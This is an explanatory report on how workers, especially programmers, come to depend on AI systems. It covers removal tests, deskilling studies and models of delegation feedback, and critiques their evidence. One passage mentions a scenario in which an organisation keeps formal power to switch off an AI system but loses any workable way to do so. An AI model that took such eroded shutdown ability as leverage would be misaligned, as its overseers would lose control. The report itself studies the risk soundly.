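# Dependence and the ability to leave in human–AI working relationships

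## What dependence and exit mean between people and AI

People now do much of their paid work with AI systems, and over time each side can come to depend more or less on the other. A person depends on an AI system to the extent that their work would suffer without it, and an AI system depends on people to the extent that it needs their instructions, corrections or upkeep to produce anything useful. Exit means ending the arrangement and carrying on with tolerable losses. Dependence makes a right to leave less useful, because a person may be free to stop using an AI system but have no workable way to do so.

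Software development is a good example because AI use there is already routine. In a survey of practitioners reported in *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 93.4% of respondents used AI several times a day. A programmer might work with a coding agent, an AI system that reads, edits and runs code with little supervision. Before such tools existed, according to *Agents That Teach* (2026), a programmer fixing a bug would search for answers, read explanations, weigh alternatives and write a fix that she could justify. Now she describes the bug to the agent and looks over the change it proposes, though she may not always look closely. One developer interviewed for the survey admitted to occasionally submitting AI-generated code without adequate review, and said of working with AI that "the dependency has become much greater".

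### Facultative and obligate dependence

The terms for degrees of dependence come from biology. Nguyen, van Baalen and colleagues (2020), in *On the difficult evolutionary transition from the free-living lifestyle to obligate symbiosis*, call a symbiosis facultative if the partners do not necessarily need each other to survive or reproduce, and obligate if at least one of them cannot complete its life cycle alone. They add that only one partner may depend on the other, so anyone using these terms should specify which partner is meant.

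The same definitions apply to work. Dependence is **facultative** when a party does better with its partner but can carry on without it. It is **obligate** when a party can no longer do the work, or survive, without its partner. It is **asymmetric** when one party would lose much more than the other if the relationship ended. A programmer who would only be slower without her agent depends on it facultatively. If she could no longer repair the code she is responsible for without it, her dependence would be obligate, no matter how much the agent needed her. There are many degrees between facultative and obligate dependence.

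None of these words implies that something has gone wrong. Handing work to a machine is often sensible, and *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) argues that the abilities people should keep depend on their role. A programmer loses little by forgetting the details of a language she rarely uses, but she needs to be able to read the agent's changes if her job includes approving them.

### The removal test

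The **removal test** takes one partner away and measures how far the other's performance falls. If *W* is a party's output with its partner and *A* its output alone, the proportional fall is (*W* − *A*) / *W*. Suppose the programmer completes 20 tasks a month with the agent and 12 without it. The fall is 8/20, or 40%. If she could complete none without it, the fall would be 100%.

The 40% figure is not enough to determine whether her dependence is obligate, because that also depends on how much work her employer requires. At 12 tasks a month, she can keep working for an employer who accepts 10, but not for one who insists on 18. The figure also doesn't show how the gap arose. If she completed 12 tasks a month before the agent arrived, the agent has added to her output without reducing what she can do alone. If she used to complete 16, she has lost a quarter of what she could do unaided. A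 removal test can therefore provide evidence of skill loss only when its result is compared with an earlier measurement.

Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026), in *When AI performs, what remains?*, propose a test for whole organisations: if the AI assistant stopped working for a week, would the teams perform as well as they did before adopting it? The experiments on unaided performance that the paper reviews had mixed results.

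Running the test on people is difficult because they may decline to take it. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked 57 experienced open-source developers to submit tasks of their own choosing, then decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Among developers returning from an earlier study, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, though the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. But 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One compared the old way of working to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. The withheld tasks were probably those on which AI helps most, so the experiment probably understates how much time AI saves. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which likely put some people off for reasons unrelated to dependence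 on AI. And reluctance to work without AI is weak evidence of being unable to.

### Losing skill, or falling behind with the same skill

A worker can become dependent through **deskilling**, a fall in what she can do unaided caused by handing the work to a machine. One respondent in the practitioner survey reported this of a whole team, whose members solved fewer problems by hand as they relied more on AI. Riva and colleagues distinguish deskilling from "never-skilling", in which a trainee who works with AI from the start fails to acquire the skill at all. Such a trainee has no earlier, higher level of skill to compare with, so never-skilling has to be measured against what trainees learned before AI was introduced.

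A worker can also become dependent on AI without losing any skill, if the people around her come to expect what only AI-assisted work can deliver. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests (accepted changes to shared code) per engineer within a year. By April 2026, output per developer had nearly doubled. An average programmer who had kept working by hand at her old pace would have lost no skill but produced about half as much as her colleagues. Merged pull requests are a crude measure of useful work, as He and colleagues acknowledge, but they were the measure the company had chosen.

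Other employers have made the expectation explicit. He and colleagues mention Shopify, which calls effective AI use a fundamental expectation of every employee, and Coinbase, which dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools. Formal pressure may not be necessary. Scientific American describes research at one US technology company where employees took on more tasks and worked faster after adopting AI, although the company had not required them to use it.

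Practice can restore the programmer's skill if it has faded, but does little if the skill is intact and the employer has doubled the target. An ordinary removal test gives the same result in both cases.

### Outside option, pre-AI baseline and exit cost

To judge whether the programmer can leave without losing too much, we can compare her present position with either of two things that are easy to confuse. Her **outside option** is what she would get now if the relationship ended. Her **pre-AI baseline** is what she had before it began, which can be more than her outside option.

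Suppose a programmer earned 100 units before coding agents, earns 90 while working with one, and would earn 60 if she stopped. She is right to keep using the agent, because she earns 30 more with it than her outside option of 60, but she is still 10 below her baseline of 100. An observer who considers only the outside option will take her continued use of the agent as proof that it has improved her life. If she instead earned 120 with the agent, she would lose 60 by giving it up, because her earnings would fall to 60 rather than return to 100. An observer who considers only the baseline would put that loss at 20.

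Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, distinguishes the same two benchmarks for humans and AI as whole populations. The "no-interaction baseline" is what each side would have if the two had never met, and the "disagreement point" is what each would get if they reached no agreement. In Mohseni's account, bargaining guarantees each side only its disagreement point, so both can accept a deal that leaves the weaker side below its no-interaction baseline.

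The **exit cost** is everything a party gives up by leaving, including lost skill, money, time, data and competitive position. In the example, pay accounts for 30 or 60 units of it. The exit cost also includes the hours she would spend relearning how the code works and, if she cannot take it with her, whatever the agent has stored about her projects and habits.

### The parties, and what each could leave

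"The person" and "the AI" are shorthand for at least four parties. The *worker* does the job. The *employer* decides which tools the worker may or must use and how much output is enough. The *AI agent* carries out tasks. The *provider* is the company that runs the AI system and can change it, set its price or withdraw it. Whether the agent is a party in its own right is open to dispute. Mohseni argues that if AI remains a tool without goals of its own, the other party is whoever controls it. Here, "the AI side" means the agent together with its provider, though their needs can differ. For example, an agent may be unable to finish a job without someone to check its work, while its provider would lose little if one customer left.

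People who work with an AI model through a tool also depend on the model's provider, as a dispute over the coding tool Cursor showed. In August 2026, after SpaceX had acquired Cursor, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would end its contract to supply the tool with models, using its right to cancel after a change of control. OpenAI proposed 12 November as the cut-off date, extended access beyond it, and then reached a new agreement in early December, according to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). For about three months, programmers who used those models through Cursor could not be sure of keeping them, and nothing in their own work affected the outcome.

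With several parties there are several ways to leave, and the cost of one says little about the cost of another.

- **Doing without AI** is the most demanding, and it is what the removal test measures.
- **Changing provider** keeps the AI and replaces the company. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) points to one cost of this, the loss of the context that a system has accumulated about its user when that record cannot move with them.
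- **Changing employer** helps if the pressure to use AI comes from one firm, and much less if it comes from the whole trade. Barth (2026) reports that some technology companies refuse to hire candidates who cannot show fluency with AI.
- **Ending a single task** means taking back one piece of work and leaving the rest with the agent. Four interviewees in the practitioner survey already drew such a line: they delegated coding and kept control of business logic or major decisions.

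Changing provider also assumes that the alternatives are working. ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all had disruptions on the morning of 3 September 2026, so a customer of one would have found little relief in switching to another. This was a mild, unplanned removal test, because service returned within a few hours and most people could wait.

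### Person, organisation and society

A firm can keep a skill that most of its members have lost. If three of its two hundred engineers can still rebuild a critical system by hand, and the firm has documented and rehearsed the procedure, its dependence on the agent may be facultative even though the other 197 engineers' dependence is obligate. Conversely, every engineer might be able to program unaided, but the firm might have cut too many staff to handle the work without the agent. Riva and colleagues therefore assess individuals and organisations separately. They also assess both separately from the joint performance of people and AI, which can improve while human ability declines.

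An organisation's formal powers are a poor guide to how easily it can stop using an AI system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how an organisation could keep the legal authority and physical access to switch a system off, yet find it increasingly hard to do so because it has no workable alternative. Fallback systems, retained expertise and tested changeover procedures make switching it off easier.

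Firms can usually hire people with the skills they lack, provided that somebody still has those skills. *Vibe Coding* (2026) warns that if organisations stop hiring junior developers today, they will have no senior ones in five to ten years. This forecast assumes that no other form of training replaces junior jobs. But it shows how a choice that is harmless when one firm makes it could, if many firms make it, leave all of them unable to hire the skills they were counting on.

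### Four cases and two readings

If one asks of each side whether it could carry on without the other at a bearable cost, there are four possible answers.

| Who can leave | The programmer without the agent | The AI side without the programmer |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Works more slowly but meets her targets | Completes the work with little or no help |
| Only the person | Meets her targets | Stalls without her instructions and corrections |
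| Only the AI side | Cannot do the job to the required standard | Completes the work with little or no help |
| Neither | Cannot do the job to the required standard | Stalls without her instructions and corrections |

A pair's place in the table holds for a particular task, time and level. The programmer might be able to leave when the work is a small repair, but not when it is a large system that the agent wrote. A pair's place can also change. Chomicki, Kiers and Renner (2020) stress in *The Evolution of Mutualistic Dependence* that partners in living partnerships can become more or less dependent.

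One-way dependence, in which only the AI side can leave, can be read in two ways. On the **fusion** reading, the person and the AI system are becoming a *composite agent*, meaning that they pursue goals as one unit. The programmer's inability to work alone would then be a sign that she has become part of a larger agent. This idea has a biological model. *Variation and asymmetry in host-symbiont dependence in a microbial symbiosis* (Minter, Lowe and colleagues, 2018) describes the evolution of mutual dependence as a major transition in individuality, in which separate organisms come to form a new individual.

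On the **subordination** reading, there are still two parties, but one sets the other's goals and terms, and the second cannot refuse or leave without losing more than it can bear. The party setting the terms could be the agent, the provider that prices the service, or the employer that makes using it a condition of the job. Testing the fusion reading means asking whether the programmer and the agent really pursue goals as a unit, while testing the subordination reading means asking who decides what she works on and what happens to her if she refuses.

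## How people lose the ability to work without AI

A programmer who can't manage without her AI agent may be in that position for one of three reasons. She may never have learned the skill, she may have forgotten it for lack of practice, or she may still have it but give up sooner when the agent is gone. Her output drops without the agent in each case, but the remedies differ. She needs teaching if she never learned the skill and practice if she forgot it. If she gives up too soon, she may only need a better reason to keep going.

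When someone loses access to AI, the size of the drop in their performance doesn't show how much skill they have lost. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) had 704 adults in the UK practise fraction problems, some with an AI assistant and some without, and then tested everyone unaided. People who had only the assistant solved 77% of the practice problems and 62% of the test problems, while people who practised without AI went from 68% to 65%. The two groups finished 3 points apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance, so most of the fall in the AI group came from losing the help rather than losing skill. A comparison group that never had AI can therefore replace the earlier measurement that a removal test otherwise needs.

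### Never learning the skill

When a learner asks AI for a finished answer, she completes the task without practising the steps she would otherwise have taken, such as trying an approach, getting it wrong and working out why. When later tested without AI, she scores below people who learned the same material without it.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this on programmers in a study linked to the AI company Anthropic. They recruited 52 people who had used Python for more than a year but had never used Trio, a code library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio as fast as they could. Half of them, chosen at random, had a chat assistant that would write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

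The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, an effect size (Cohen's *d*) of 0.74. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Anthropic gives the averages as 50% with AI and 67% without, a gap of 17 percentage points, though 4.15 points out of 27 is about 15. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

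The gap between programmers who used AI and those who didn't was widest on debugging questions. Those without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned. This is a concern for people who check an agent's code, because they need to know how to debug.

Within the AI group, scores varied widely with what people asked the AI for. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted people into six patterns.

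| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
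| Had it find errors or check the code again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose how to work, so the stronger programmers may have asked better questions. Still, the seven people who asked only about concepts did about as well as the group without AI.

Shen and Tamkin also had trouble keeping the comparison group from using AI. In two early trials, 25% to 35% of that group used it despite being told not to. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform and checked compliance on screen recordings.

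Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) found a similar loss in a study of nearly 1,000 students at a large high school in Turkey (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*). In autumn 2023, students in about fifty classrooms across three year groups had four 90-minute maths sessions, which covered some 15% of the semester's curriculum (PsyPost, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). One group practised with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which drew on input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers (Knowledge at Wharton, *Without Guardrails Generative AI Can Harm Education*). A control group had only textbooks and notes.

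GPT Base improved students' results during practice. But *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, another version of the paper, reports that once these students lost access, they scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. The hints in GPT Tutor removed most of this loss. Maier and colleagues point out that the GPT Base students didn't notice their decline, so they had no reason to change how they used it.

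Help can also slow learning without stopping it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), 124 adults with degrees worked on puzzles in which five logical rules fix the order of six objects. Everyone worked alone for about 8 minutes, then with or without help for 20 minutes, then alone again. In the middle period, 42 people had no help. The other 82 could press a button to have a simulated AI, which was always right, reveal the correct place of one object. A solved puzzle earned one point, and each request for help took away 0.1 points for 43 of them and 0.18 points for the other 39.

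All three groups improved with practice. People with no help gained 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, those with expensive help gained 1.66, and those with cheap help gained 1.32. This order is consistent with cheap help displacing practice, but the evidence is weak. The difference in gains between no help and cheap help is significant only in a one-sided test at the 10% level. The same is true of the difference in how often people asked for help, which was 6.7 times each when it was cheap and 3.3 times when it was expensive. In the last period the groups were equally accurate, but people who had had cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people who had had none.

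### Forgetting a skill already held

An experienced worker maintains much of her skill by doing her job. If AI takes over part of the job, she stops practicing that part. She would then score below her pre-AI baseline on a removal test, but few employers have a record of that baseline.

The most discussed evidence on whether people lose skills after working with AI comes from colonoscopy. Endoscopists, the doctors who perform it, look for bowel growths called adenomas, which can become cancerous. Some now use non-generative AI software that marks suspicious areas on the video image. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked at colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists performed without the software, before and after their centres introduced it. Riva and colleagues give the sample as 795 procedures before and 648 after. The adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which a doctor finds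 at least one adenoma, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. At the old rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 later patients. They were experienced before the software arrived, so the fall can't be explained by their never having learned to work without it.

It may not be a case of forgetting either. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, set out the objections, which include a published critique by Ahmad (2025):

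- The patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection rates.
- Budzyń and colleagues did not report withdrawal times, meaning how long the doctors spent looking as they drew the instrument out. Readers therefore can't tell whether the doctors had simply become quicker.
- The number of adenomas per procedure and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which is hard to square with doctors having become worse at seeing them.
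- In an earlier randomised trial, Ladabaum and colleagues (2023) found that software of this kind didn't improve detection at all, so it is unclear what the doctors would have come to depend on.

The last two objections are weaker than they look. With only 19 doctors, a real fall in the rarer findings might not be statistically significant. And doctors might search less carefully because the software is searching too, even if the two together find no more than the doctor used to find alone. The differences between patients are a more serious problem, because the study had no comparison group of doctors who worked without the software over the same period. Even if the decline is real, we can't tell from the figures whether the doctors had lost the skill or were searching less carefully.

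Airline pilots have long worked with automation. Margondai and colleagues summarise a study by Casner and colleagues (2014), who found that automation left pilots' manual flying skills largely intact, but pilots became worse at keeping track of the aircraft's situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. Their minds also wandered more. A removal test limited to handling the controls would have missed most of this loss. Similarly, a programmer might still write a short function by hand easily but be unable to work out why a large system keeps failing.

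Research on older tools doesn't settle what to expect from AI. Margondai and colleagues cite a study in which habitual users of satellite navigation had worse spatial memory, and their spatial memory declined faster over three years. But two reviews of calculator use in schools, covering 79 and 54 studies, found that calculators improved students' problem-solving. A review of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults linked technology use to a lower risk of cognitive impairment, though healthier people may simply be more likely to use technology. Generative AI could have different effects because a calculator user still has to work out what to calculate, while a chatbot can do the whole exercise. Margondai and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis with only early support.

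### Giving up sooner

People with an AI assistant rarely have to stay stuck on a problem, because they can get an answer in seconds. As a result, they stop practising how to keep going when they can't yet see a solution. A removal test, in which they work without the AI, should therefore show them giving up on more problems as well as getting more wrong.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes three randomised experiments with 1,222 adults in the United States. Participants worked through a series of short problems, either alone or with the AI model GPT-5 in a sidebar. The assistant already had the solutions, so a user could get one just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did three more problems unaided. Participants could skip any problem.

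| Experiment | People analysed | Solved unaided, after AI | Solved unaided, never had AI | Effect size | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 0.45 | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 0.20 | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 0.42 | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the loss. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but weak participants with AI could reach three by copying, so fewer of them were excluded than in the control group. In the second experiment, they screened everyone with a short test before the AI appeared. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. The reading experiment, which also had a pretest, still showed a gap of 13 points, though with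 only 168 people the true effect could be anywhere from slight to large.

About half of that reading gap came from people giving up. After using AI, they skipped 7% more of the problems and got roughly another 6% wrong. To explain the skipping, Liu and colleagues suggest that people used to instant answers may come to feel that a problem shouldn't take long, and that people who never work alone don't find out what they are capable of. The experiments didn't test either explanation.

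Participants also had little reason to persist. Liu and colleagues paid them the same whatever they scored and told them that wrong answers carried no penalty. Wu and colleagues, who paid a bonus for each solved puzzle, found that people who had received cheap help became slower than the others but no less accurate. The tasks differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that some of the lost persistence might return if people were rewarded for persisting, as someone with a deadline usually is.

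### What prevented the loss

People who used AI for hints or explanations generally kept more skill than people who used it for answers. In the second fraction experiment, 61% of participants with AI said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the test problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as people who never had AI. The 12% who said they had ignored the assistant solved 89%. They can't have learned anything from an assistant they didn't use, so they were probably more capable or motivated to begin with, despite similar pretest scores. The people who asked for hints may have been more capable too.

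Random assignment avoids this problem. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) identifies six experiments that randomly steered learners towards different ways of using the same AI tool. In four of them, steering learners towards doing more of the thinking themselves raised their later unaided scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. One of these gains, 0.18, came from the hints in Bastani and colleagues' experiment. Of the other two experiments, one found that students learned no more from a step-by-step tutor than from ChatGPT. In the other, written guidance stopped students from pasting in whole questions but didn't improve their exam results. All six experiments compared ways of using AI, so they don't show whether learners did better than they would have without it.

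Maier and colleagues cite evidence that withholding answers can discourage weaker learners, and that some users get round the restriction. In their own experiment, in August 2026, they left the answers available and tried to change what people asked for. After each practice problem, some participants read a short note that described how they had used the assistant, explained what that meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice on the next problem. Others earned 10 points for a correct answer if they used no AI or asked only for general guidance, 5 if they asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they asked for the full answer. Another group received both the notes and the points.

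The notes roughly halved the odds that someone would ask for a full answer. They also raised the odds of solving a test problem by about half, although the confidence interval (2% lower to 133% higher) just includes no effect. People who had only the notes solved 67% of the test problems, compared with 62% for those with plain AI and 65% for those without AI, so at best the notes brought people back to the level of those who never had AI. The points didn't improve test results. With them, people used the assistant less often, but still mostly asked for the full answer when they used it.

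Plain AI did no significant harm in this experiment, even though the task was modelled on one in which Liu and colleagues had found a loss. There are at least two likely reasons. Maier and colleagues' assistant gave only guidance unless someone explicitly asked for the answer, and fewer than 40% of the people with plain AI ever did. The researchers also told participants in advance that they would take the test unaided. But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a loss as large as the one in Liu and colleagues' second experiment, so the two results don't contradict each other.

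It may also help to try a problem before asking AI about it. Using a statistical model, Wu and colleagues found that people who spent more of their time on a puzzle before asking for help gained more skill, while the number of requests made no difference. This is a weak correlation, but someone who tries first can still use AI as often as she likes.

### Unaided skill above the level of people without AI

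Some people who have had access to AI later do better without it than people who never had it. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it, with a random half allowed to use AI. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, the students who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they scored 3.9 points higher than the others, who averaged 50.0%, though that difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. They also wrote somewhat better essays without AI. Both groups had studied for the same length of time, but the students with access to AI spent less of it writing and more of it reading and searching.

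More students broke the test rules in the AI group than in the control group, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this could explain 17% to 22% of the immediate gain. Nobody broke the rules a week later. The benefit also did not clearly extend to everyone. The 9% of AI users who had the AI do the work handed in much better essays than the control group in the first session but did no better than the control group a week later.

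Shen and Tamkin had also given people up to 35 minutes with new material, and found the opposite. The participants' goals may explain the difference. The students knew they were there to learn and that their pay depended partly on how well they did, while the programmers were told to finish as fast as possible for a flat fee. Most paid work is more like the programmers' situation, particularly at a company that counts merged pull requests.

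Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other studies and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations from learning with AI (confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). Many studies in this field test specially designed tutors, and some compare AI with another form of teaching, so the average isn't a good guide to how much people learn from ordinary chatbots. The few results they cite on working adults are mixed. Customer-support agents appear to have learned from an AI assistant. Senior patent lawyers did better unaided after using an AI drafting tool, but junior ones did not. Perhaps the senior lawyers already knew enough to understand why the tool's drafts were good or bad.

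### How far these losses are from obligate dependence

The measured losses were partial, and none of these people had become unable to do the task. People who had used AI still solved 76% of the reading problems, about 15% fewer than people who hadn't. The shortfall was 17% for the Turkish students and 21% for the endoscopists. Losses of this size might make someone miss a strict target.

The participants had also mostly used AI for a short time. The experiments by Liu and colleagues took about 15 minutes, and those by Shen and Tamkin and by Wu and colleagues took about an hour. All of them tested people right after they used AI, so the loss might have faded by the next day or grown with months of use. The participants did not hand over whole projects to an agent. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to cause larger losses than their chat assistant did, because people have to think less about what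 to ask, but they did not test one.

The longer studies give weaker evidence of cause and effect. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a working paper by Strömberg and colleagues (2026), who followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months. After students took up AI, their homework marks rose, but they did worse in closed-book exams and later in entrance exams. Strömberg and colleagues did not assign AI at random, so something else may have changed for these students at the same time. According to Contractor and Reyes, the loss was concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest, while AI users who took as long as non-users scored the same. That fits the short experiments, in which people lost most when they had AI do the work. Rani and colleagues (2026) ran sessions over several weeks and found that people's accuracy on new questions straight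 after using AI fell from week to week. They had no comparison group without AI, so accuracy might have fallen anyway.

None of the experiments measured how quickly people recover, so nobody can say how much of the loss is permanent. To find out, researchers would need to let those who had fallen behind practise unaided, and time how long they took to catch up. For example, the programmer whose unaided output has fallen from 16 tasks a month to 12 might need anywhere from two weeks to a year of working by hand to get back to 16. She could leave her agent fairly easily if it took two weeks, but her employer probably wouldn't wait a year.

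## When delegation and skill loss feed each other

People at work have more say in how much they hand over to AI than participants did in most experiments on skill loss, and their choice depends partly on how good they are without help. A programmer who has become slower at debugging has more reason to give the next bug to her agent, but she then misses the practice of fixing it, which lowers her skill further. A small loss could therefore grow until she can't do the job alone, even if each decision to delegate was sensible when she made it.

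Whether the loss grows depends on how fast she forgets, how fast she relearns, and how strongly she reacts to the gap between her own work and the agent's. No study has measured all three in the same people, so most of what researchers can say about the loop comes from mathematical models.

### Two equations for skill and delegation

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model the loop with one equation for skill and one for delegation:

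d*H*/d*t* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*

d*D*/d*t* = *γ*(*K* − *H*)(1 − *D*)*D* + *δD*(1 − *D*)*D̄*

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *H* | Human capability at the task, from 0 (none) to 1 (full competence) |
| *D* | Share of tasks the person delegates, from 0 to 1 |
| *D̄* | Average share that everyone delegates |
| *K* | The AI's capability, on the same scale as *H* |
| *α*, *β* | Rates of learning and forgetting |
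| *ε* | A small capacity to relearn from nothing, set at 0.01 |
| *γ* | How strongly people respond to the gap between *K* and *H* |
| *δ* | Strength of social pressure |

The first equation sets learning against forgetting. People learn only from the tasks they don't delegate, so the learning term includes the factor (1 − *D*). They learn slowly when they know almost nothing, because they have little to build on, and again near mastery, because little is left to learn. They forget in proportion to how much they delegate.

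In the second equation, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when others delegate, and this social pressure can outweigh skill. The weights on the two effects, *γ* and *δ*, are both 0.5 in the standard settings, so a programmer who is better than the AI by 0.05 will still hand over more and more work if her colleagues delegate more than 5% of theirs on average.

If *K* is below 1, people can end up in either of two stable states: full skill with no delegation (*H* = 1, *D* = 0), or full delegation with no skill left (*H* = 0, *D* = 1), which is the most extreme form of obligate dependence. A saddle point lies between them, where learning exactly offsets forgetting and delegation is constant. A boundary runs through the saddle point, and the side a person starts on determines which state she reaches. With *K* at 0.85 and the paper's standard rates (*α* = 0.05, *β* =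 0.03), the saddle point is at a skill of about 0.94 and delegation of about 9%. Someone at that point would slide into dependence if she delegated slightly more and recover full skill if she delegated slightly less.

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, prove that a similar pair of equations has the same structure. They also show that feedback causes it, since two stable outcomes appear only when a person adjusts how much she delegates based on how well she and the AI are doing. If she always delegates the same share of her work, the model has only one stable outcome. At the default settings, someone who always delegates 30% ends up with 54% of full skill wherever she starts. Beginners are the most exposed, because at low skill even a little delegation can put them on the wrong side of the boundary.

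### The claimed threshold at 0.85

Park and colleagues' main claim is that human skill collapses abruptly once AI capability passes about 0.85. They call this the enrichment paradox, after a result in ecology in which a richer food supply destabilises predator and prey populations.

Park and colleagues found the threshold by simulating 100 people over 200 time steps. Everyone began with skill near 0.8 and delegation near 10%. Average skill at the end was above 0.80 when *K* was below 0.80. It was 0.59 when *K* was 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.05 at 0.95. The threshold is the value of *K* at which average final skill falls most steeply. It doesn't come from the equations, in which the state of full skill stays stable until *K* reaches 1.

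A different starting point would move the threshold. In the paper's stability diagram, people who begin with skill of 0.95 and delegation of 2% keep nearly all their skill until *K* approaches 1. So 0.85 is roughly the threshold for one particular group, and a more skilled or more cautious group could work with a better AI without tipping into skill loss. When Park and colleagues varied the other settings, the threshold moved between about 0.82 and 0.92, but they don't report varying the starting point.

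The simulation's results also differ from those of the printed equations. With *K* at 0.8, the simulated people kept most of their skill, but solving the equations from the same starting point, at the standard rates, leads to full dependence. The likely reason is scope, the share of tasks that AI can do, which Park and colleagues set at 0.7 in the simulation but leave out of the equations. They also use scope to explain why calculators did no great harm, because a calculator is nearly perfect but does only arithmetic. Without scope, the equations predict that people would lose their arithmetic skills to any calculator that was as good as they were.

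In Huang and Vishnoi's model, dependence gradually becomes more likely as AI improves. At the default settings, the saddle point falls from 11% delegation when the AI's skill is 0.80 to 8% at 0.85 and 5% at 0.90. People can safely delegate less as the AI's skill rises, with no abrupt change at 0.85.

### What the calibrations test

Park and colleagues say they calibrated the model to four kinds of work. For each, they chose the forgetting rate *β* that reproduced a published loss of skill.

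| Group | Loss | Period | Forgetting rate *β* |
|---|---|---|---|
| School students using GPT-4 | 17% | 4 sessions | 0.047 per session |
| Endoscopists | 21% | 12 weeks | 0.02 per week |
| Satellite navigation users | 30% | 36 months | 0.01 per month |
| Airline pilots | 38% | 240 months | 0.002 per month |

If someone delegates everything, *D* is 1, the learning term is zero, and the first equation becomes d*H*/d*t* = −*βH*, which is exponential decay. At a forgetting rate of 0.02 a week, the skill left after 12 weeks is exp(−0.02 × 12), or about 79%. This matches the endoscopists' 21% loss, but the match doesn't test the model, because Park and colleagues calculated the 0.02 from that 21%.

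Each of the four calibrations fits this formula to one measured loss by adjusting one rate, so a straight line would fit just as well. The calibrations leave out the AI's capability, the response to the gap and social pressure, so they would have given the same results even if there were no feedback and no threshold. Park and colleagues accept much of this. They write that the evidence supports their decay rates but not the threshold or the two stable states, which remain hypotheses.

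Two of the losses are also rough guesses. The 38% is the share of pilots who failed tests of situational awareness, which isn't the same as every pilot losing 38% of their skill. The 30% is an inference from a correlation between using satellite navigation and poorer spatial memory.

### Whether the lost skill can come back

Park and colleagues describe the dependent state as practically irreversible. At their standard rates, they say, a person starting from zero without AI needs about 2,000 time units to get back to half of full skill, and a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover.

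Their own equation gives a much shorter time. With the AI gone, *D* is 0 and skill grows at *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*). The time from zero to one half is then

*t* = ln[(0.5 + *ε*) / (0.5*ε*)] / [*α*(1 + *ε*)]

With *ε* at 0.01, this is about 4.6/*α*, or 92 time units when *α* is 0.05. The figure of 2,000 is 1/(*αε*), which assumes that learning stays as slow as it is at the start, but in this equation people learn faster as their skill returns. Elsewhere in the paper, Park and colleagues give a recovery time of 77.8 units, about what the equation yields for someone whose skill starts at 0.01 instead of zero.

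The claim about centuries fails for the same reason. At the standard forgetting rate, full delegation takes about 154 time units to reduce skill from 1 to 0.01. If those 154 units were a decade, returning to a skill level of one half without AI would take about five years. That would still be a serious loss for a hospital or an airline, but a training programme could repair it.

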